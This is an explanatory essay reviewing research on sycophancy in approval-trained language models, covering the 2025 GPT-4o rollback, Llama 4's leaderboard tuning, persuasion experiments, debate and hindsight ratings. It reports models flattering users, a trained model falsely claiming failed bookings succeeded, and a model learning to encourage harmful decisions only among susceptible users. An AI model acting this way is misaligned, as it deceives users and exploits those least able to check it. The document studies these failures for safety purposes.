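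Crowd workers who compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections also tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't allowed to look anything up, and they weren't the users who had stated the misconceptions. The experiment therefore shows that people who can't check an answer sometimes prefer a persuasive wrong one, but it doesn't measure how much people like being agreed with. A user who held the misconception might well have been harder to correct.

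It was also unclear how much of the models' sycophancy came from training on preferences. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. When Sharma and colleagues instead used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three forms they measured became less common.

Researchers at Meta have since looked at more preference data, including votes from ordinary users. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid, so that they could separate deserved agreement from sycophancy. The model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92% of the time.

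| Source of the preferences | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena visitors | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one answer agreed with the user more than the other, Arena's visitors chose it about 59% of the time, a mild preference. Much of this preference was harmless because it appeared where the user had made a valid claim.

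The exception was invalid claims about morals or relationships. For these, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points on Arena, compared with 3.4 points among Anthropic's crowd workers. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. The Arena result fits the idea that people are more easily flattered when they judge answers to their own questions. But Arena's visitors usually compared answers from two different models, which differ in many other ways. The sample may also be small, since the paper includes any category with more than 100 comparisons. With only 100, the 23-point figure would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

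#### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people that isolated the effect of agreement by randomly assigning who received it. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that sided with either them or the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

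Participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues reported the size of the effect on quality in their 2025 preprint of the same title, which covers only two of the experiments. Ratings were about 9% higher in both, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale in the live chats.

In the live chats, the sycophantic replies also made participants feel about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Telling people a reply came from an AI instead of a person did not significantly change either judgment.

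These experiments show that agreement causes approval, which the preference data can't show. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the experiments don't show whether people would choose the flattering one if they saw both. In the imagined disputes, participants who weren't flattered were told they were wrong, so part of the gap may reflect a dislike of criticism. A quarrel with a friend also has no reference label for who was right. The community's verdict is a reasonable substitute in the imagined disputes, but in the live chats some participants may have been in the right.

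Cheng and colleagues found that 11 commercial models gave flattering replies without special instructions, endorsing users' actions 49% more often than people did. In disputes where an online community had not sided with the poster, the models did so 51% of the time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

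OpenAI published two explanations. On 29 April, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On 2 May, it gave a more detailed explanation with several causes. The update had combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, and included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

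Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. To see how that can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower than an honest one on the main signal but 1 point higher on users' ratings.

| Weight on users' ratings | Flattering answer's advantage |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.26 |
| 20% | 0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.12 |
| 30% | 0.7 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × 1 = +0.02 |

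If two changes each shift the weight by ten percentage points, honesty is still the better strategy after either one alone, but flattery is better after both. Testing the changes separately would not reveal the problem.

OpenAI's pre-release checks also missed the sycophancy, and none of them tested for it specifically. The automatic tests and A/B tests looked good. None of the expert testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than some testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

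The case is good evidence that an approval metric can favour a model that its developer considers worse. It is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that the thumbs-up signal had probably amplified the shift, so its accounts don't show whether the update would have been sycophantic without that signal. The accounts also give no accuracy figures, and a model that praises a bad business plan may still get as many facts right as before.

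Not all user feedback was misleading. OpenAI was monitoring user feedback, among other signals, in the two days before it acted, so feedback from the full release may have helped reveal what had not shown up in the small A/B test.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when users eventually discover that an answer was bad. It would help less with the quarrels in Cheng's study, because a user who was told she was right might stay pleased with the chatbot for years.

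### Training on simulated users

OpenAI withdrew its update within days. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what might happen if a developer kept training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used language models to simulate the users because repeating the process with real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. The main model they trained was a version of Llama 3 that had already been through safety training.

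In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

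In another setting, users wanted support for a harmful decision. Most rewarded sound advice, and only 2% rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise that 2% from background information about them and to encourage them, while giving everyone else sound advice.

This result is less strange than it sounds. Suppose sound advice earns a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible ones, while bad advice earns one from 10% and 90%. If 2% of users are susceptible, the model's approval rate is:

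- 78.8% if it gives everyone sound advice
- 11.6% if it gives everyone bad advice
- 80.2% if it gives bad advice only to susceptible users

The last strategy wins by 1.4 points, and 98 users in 100 would not notice anything wrong. Average scores easily hide this behaviour. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original.

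The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, and they concede that some of their scenarios are unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn through training to exploit susceptible users, if such users exist and the model can recognise them. It can't show how many real users are susceptible, or whether any commercial chatbot has learned to exploit them.

### Llama 4 on the public leaderboard

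A developer can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Its announcement cited a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025), which was not the version that people could download.

LMArena, which then ran the leaderboard, responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles. According to The Decoder (2025), the model consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, features that tend to attract votes or high scores from reward models. In a statement that Willison reproduces, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and announced a change to its rules. AiNews reports that the downloadable version ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5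 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it.

Meta had not clearly broken a rule. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental". But The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the company had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit".

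*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Testing many variants raises the best score even if none is better than the others. If 27 equally good models each had a random scoring error of about ten points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. If the variants did differ, picking the top scorer would favour whatever voters liked, even without training on their votes.

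The gap between the two versions of Maverick is a clear sign that a developer can raise a model's vote score without similarly improving the model it releases. But the votes don't show whether the experimental version made more factual errors, and it may have been equally accurate and just more fun to talk to.

### Other sources of sycophancy in newer models

AI judges can also reward agreement, so a developer that ignored users' ratings could still end up with a sycophantic model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using an AI judge told to emphasise values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained with a judge told to play those values down. The researchers had looked for values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes increased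 sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

Personal information had a larger effect, without any further training. The same researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written as if from a particular invented user and meant to invite undeserved agreement. Putting a profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A conversation with a different invented user also raised the rate, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly, so longer input alone doesn't explain the increase.

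OpenAI reported in 2025 that users' saved memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Yet it responded to the GPT-4o episode partly by promising more personalisation. Letting users choose a blunter personality could reduce flattery, but a chatbot that remembers a tenant's complaints about her landlord also has more of her opinions to agree with.

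## Whether truthful answers are the cheapest route to approval

Training on approval led the simulated shop assistant to make false claims about its products, but in the corrected reading experiment it raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The fifth premise of the original argument, that accuracy isn't always the easiest way to earn approval, may explain the difference. It matters whether a given model, on a given task and with a given rater, earns more approval by putting the same effort into being right or into looking right.

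### A simple cost model

Suppose a rater approves of every answer except the wrong ones she catches. A polished wrong answer earns 1 − d on average, where d is the chance that she catches the error. A true answer earns 1 − c, where c is the extra effort that being truthful takes, measured in the same units as approval. Answering truthfully is the better strategy when d is greater than c.

If c is 0.2, a true answer earns 0.8. A false answer earns more than that when d is 0.1 (0.9) and less when d is 0.3 (0.7).

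Telling the truth can make approval harder to win in two ways. A model has to find the right answer, such as the deposit rules where a tenant lives, and that answer may then please the tenant less than a wrong one. Finding the truth took the shop assistant almost no effort, but "no, this screen isn't 8K" pleased customers less than "yes".

A more capable model gets more deposit rules right, which lowers the first part of c. Bad news is still unwelcome, although the model may phrase it more tactfully. Its errors may also be more convincing, which lowers d. If c falls from 0.2 to 0.05 while d falls from 0.3 to 0.03, the truthful answer goes from winning to losing, because d is now smaller than c.

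Raters also reject some true answers. If they do so with probability e, answering truthfully is the better way to get approval only when d − e is greater than c. In the earlier example of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, raters first rejected 30 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, so answering truthfully was better if c was below 0.4. After training, they rejected only 18 of the wrong ones, so c had to be below 0.16.

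Penalizing errors has the same effect as raising d, the chance that a false answer is caught. If a caught error loses three points, as in one proposed benchmark scoring rule, a false answer with a d of 0.1 scores an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3, or 0.6, which is again less than a truthful answer scores.

Studies of false positive rates give rough values for d. Values for c are much harder to find, because they depend on how much training a model needs to get a subject right.

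### The case for truth

True statements agree with one another because they describe the same world. A model that invents something has to keep the invention consistent with everything else the user knows or asks about. Suppose each follow-up question has a 10% chance of exposing a false answer. After k questions,

d = 1 − 0.9^k

which is 0.10 after one question, 0.19 after two and 0.27 after three. If c is 0.2, the false answer stops paying at the third question.

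Lying is harder still against an opponent, who needs to find only one flaw in the story. Irving, Christiano and Amodei built on this idea in 2018 when they proposed that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having the systems debate each other. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) write that a central assumption of that proposal is that telling the truth is easier than lying.

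Different raters also make different mistakes, so a false claim that convinces one may not convince the next. Since an accurate answer holds up no matter who checks it, accuracy could be the simplest way for a model to please thousands of people.

These arguments work best for elaborate falsehoods. A 30-day limit fits the rest of the tenant's answer as well as a 21-day limit would, so the model has nothing to keep consistent. If she doesn't know the law, she may well miss the error every time she asks a follow-up question, so her questions aren't independent checks. A model can also treat people differently, as the one trained on simulated users did when it learned to recognise the susceptible 2%. The reward model in the corrected reading experiment had the full story, so that experiment supports the optimistic case only where the reward model can check the answer.

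### The case for predicting the rater

Suppose a rater is wrong about 10 questions in 100. If her errors are random, a model can't do better than answer truthfully, which earns approval 90 times. But if she holds the same ten false beliefs every time, a model that tells her what she believes earns approval 100 times. The highest-scoring strategy is then to predict her answers, whether or not they are true. This never scores lower than answering truthfully, because the model can still give the true answer wherever she would accept it.

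This shows which strategy scores highest, but not which takes the least effort. To gain the last ten points, the model has to learn what the rater believes as well as what is true. If that extra effort outweighs the 0.1 points of approval it gains per answer, honesty is still better. Raters' mistakes also have to be predictable. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so some of the variation in their choices must have been specific to each person, and a model can't exploit that variation without knowing who is rating it.

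Exploiting a rater doesn't always require detailed knowledge of her beliefs, though. It may be enough to learn that people like the tenant seldom rate an answer lower for giving a precise number.

*RLHS* points out that people who rate advice immediately have to guess how it will turn out, and that the advice itself influences their guess. A model can therefore raise its ratings either by giving better advice or by making people too optimistic. The paper treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

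Both cases could be right at different stages of training. Becoming more accurate may be the easiest way for a model to gain approval while it still makes errors that raters catch. Once those errors are gone, much of the remaining gain would have to come from raters' mistakes in judging answers.

### When models become more persuasive

Khan and colleagues tested the premise that truthful answers are the easiest way to win approval, using the QuALITY reading questions and judges who couldn't see the stories. In a debate, two language models that had read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In the comparison, a single adviser model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. To make the models more persuasive, the researchers generated up to 32 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing.

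When a language model was the judge, its verdicts were more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive single advisers, because the extra persuasiveness helped advisers arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one.

For these results, truth's advantage in the cost model, d − e, is twice the judges' accuracy minus one, because each side of a question came up equally often.

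| Judges | Set-up | Accuracy | Truth's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Single adviser | 78% | 0.56 |
| People | Debate | 88% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Single adviser | 54% | 0.08 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Debate | 76% | 0.52 |

A single adviser free to choose a side would therefore still have won more approval from people by arguing for the truth, unless the burden of doing so exceeded 0.56. People who saw no arguments scored 60%, so those who heard an adviser learned something even though the adviser was wrong half the time. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the advantage of arguing for the truth was so small that a slightly greater burden would have reversed it.

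The researchers found the link between persuasiveness and accuracy using language-model judges, and they selected persuasive arguments instead of training a model to produce them. Their models had already been through RLHF and often conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer, so some of the advantage of truthful answers may come from that training rather than from the difficulty of arguing for a false one. One of the two answers was also always right, which a user comparing two chatbots can't assume.

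#### Political arguments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that greater persuasion often came with lower accuracy. They had 76,977 people in the UK talk to language models that tried to change their minds on political issues. A model with web search then checked more than 466,000 claims from the conversations, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

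| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open models that send the reply a reward model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| A large Llama model told to invent information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

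The second row is the closest to training on approval, because the reward model learned from how people had reacted. This training reduced accuracy only slightly.

The most persuasive instruction told models to concentrate on facts and evidence. With this instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The facts instruction therefore produced more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones, about 16 and 10 per conversation, compared with at most about 8 and 2.

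After accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that inaccurate ones made a model more persuasive. False claims seem to have persuaded people about as well as true ones, as the cost model predicts if nobody catches them. With d near zero, even a small effort to check facts makes accuracy the worse strategy for winning approval. The instruction to invent information was a weak test of whether falsehoods increase persuasion, since it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points.

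Greater capability seemed to make truthful answers easier to produce. Among open models with the same chat training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. But GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate about 13 percentage points more often than those of the much older GPT-3.5, so how developers train a model after pretraining can affect accuracy more than its size does.

#### Conspiracy theories

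Unlike political opinions, most conspiracy theories can be labeled true or false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. An automatic fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. A version without safeguards gave similar results. The rise and the fall did not differ significantly in size with either version, so truth had no clear advantage on average. It did have an advantage among the largest changes with the version without safeguards, where 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those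 who heard the case for it.

In these first two experiments, people also gave the misleading chatbot better ratings. They rated the strength of the unguarded version's arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the chatbot that argued against the theory. People had chosen theories they half believed, so the truthful chatbot had to disagree with them, and it may have been rated lower because the truth was unwelcome. However, Costello and colleagues also report that when all four experiments were combined, people rated the truthful chatbot 0.23 standard deviations higher. The researchers don't reconcile this with their conclusion that people preferred the misleading one.

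In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its case against the theories remained about as effective, but its case for them raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of those conversations, it didn't argue for the theory at all. Even when it did, the effect was only 64% of what it had been without the instruction. Requiring accuracy therefore made GPT-4o much less persuasive when it argued for the wrong side than when it argued for the right one, as the optimistic case predicts.

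But a chatbot can also mislead people with facts. In the quarter of conversations where the claims for a theory were most accurate, belief still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. Costello and colleagues suggest that the chatbot was paltering, which means stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, and a user might not detect this by checking each sentence.

#### Why the results differ

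Khan and colleagues' comparison gives the best evidence on when persuasiveness helps judges. Both set-ups used the same stories, total word limit and software for checking quotations, but greater persuasiveness improved judges' accuracy only when the model had an opponent. In the political and conspiracy experiments, the chatbot had no opponent and no software marked which of its quotations were genuine.

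The participants also had different tasks. Khan's judges had to find the right answer and knew that a model might be arguing for the wrong one, while the others only had to report what they thought after a chat. When Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it, the case against the theory affected the posts far more than the case for it. People may be more careful, and do some of the checking themselves, when a mistake could embarrass them in public.

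In all three studies, researchers told the models which side to take. A model trained on approval instead learns to give whichever answers get more of it. These experiments therefore help estimate how much approval true and false answers get, but they don't show which kind a model would learn to give.

### Ways to catch more false answers

#### Verified quotations

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, software marked whether each quotation matched the story exactly. GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately when it saw only the quotations, less accurately when it also saw fluent arguments, and least accurately when it saw only the arguments.

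An exact match proves that the words exist, but not that they support the claim. The method also needs a source that everyone trusts and readers who heed the marks. Language-model judges sometimes accepted quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

#### Opposing arguments

A second model could tell the tenant that the limit is 21 days and quote the relevant section. She would then only need to judge which model had the better evidence, even if she didn't know which was more reliable. Debate also helped people recognise which of their verdicts to trust. When Khan and colleagues counted only verdicts with at least 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

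The obvious drawback of debate is the time it takes. Judges spent more than a thousand hours on about 6,500 verdicts in the whole project, or at least nine minutes each, far longer than most people would spend on a thumbs-up. Letting judges question the debaters didn't make the judges more accurate. When judges chose wrongly, the most common reason was that the model defending the correct answer argued badly, usually because it picked poor quotations. And if two models share a false belief about the housing code, neither will correct the other.

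An opposing argument can also help after someone has accepted a falsehood. After a chatbot had argued for a theory, Costello and colleagues warned people that it might have misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the last experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also had a corrective conversation, but the earlier drop in belief persisted. This suggests that false arguments are easier to undo than true ones. But the warning may have contributed to the correction, and most users never get one.

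#### Ratings in hindsight

Raters can catch more errors if they wait to see what happens. *RLHS* calculates how much they can still miss if they stop watching after N steps:

largest possible error in a comparison = γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − γ)

Here γ (gamma) is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the total reward is at most 10. A rater could be wrong by up to 9 when rating immediately, by up to about 1.1 after waiting 20 steps, and by up to about 0.05 after waiting 50. The formula assumes that raters correctly judge the outcomes they see.

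Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so the researchers had a simulator report whether a product met the simulated customer's needs before that customer rated the assistant. The simulator's forecasts don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant can't improve them by exaggerating. It could still learn to recommend products that the simulator wrongly predicts will meet the customer's needs.

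The researchers then tested two trained versions of Llama 3 on 200 people. They scored the benefit to the buyer as −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
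| Average benefit to the buyer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between a model that harmed its users and one that helped them, so honesty barely reduced the second model's immediate approval. The simulated customers, however, were much less satisfied with the more helpful model. In tests with a Llama 2 model, their average satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1 was 0.97 after training on immediate ratings and only 0.41 after training on hindsight ratings. The average benefit rose from −0.71 to 0.18, so a developer who looked only at satisfaction would have chosen the worse model.

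The method seems to work even with an imperfect simulator. When the small Llama 2 model simulated the outcomes itself, the average benefit was still 0.12. Training on hindsight ratings in the shop raised Llama 3's average score on a separate set of hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings resulted in a score of 0.43.

These were small models that learned from simulated customers, and the people in the final test chose from a few fixed questions and read prepared replies. Using real outcomes would avoid the simulator's mistakes, but a developer would have to wait for them and persuade users to come back and rate old answers. The users who return may mostly be angry. Users also never discover some errors, such as the tenant's wrong deadline if her landlord pays early.
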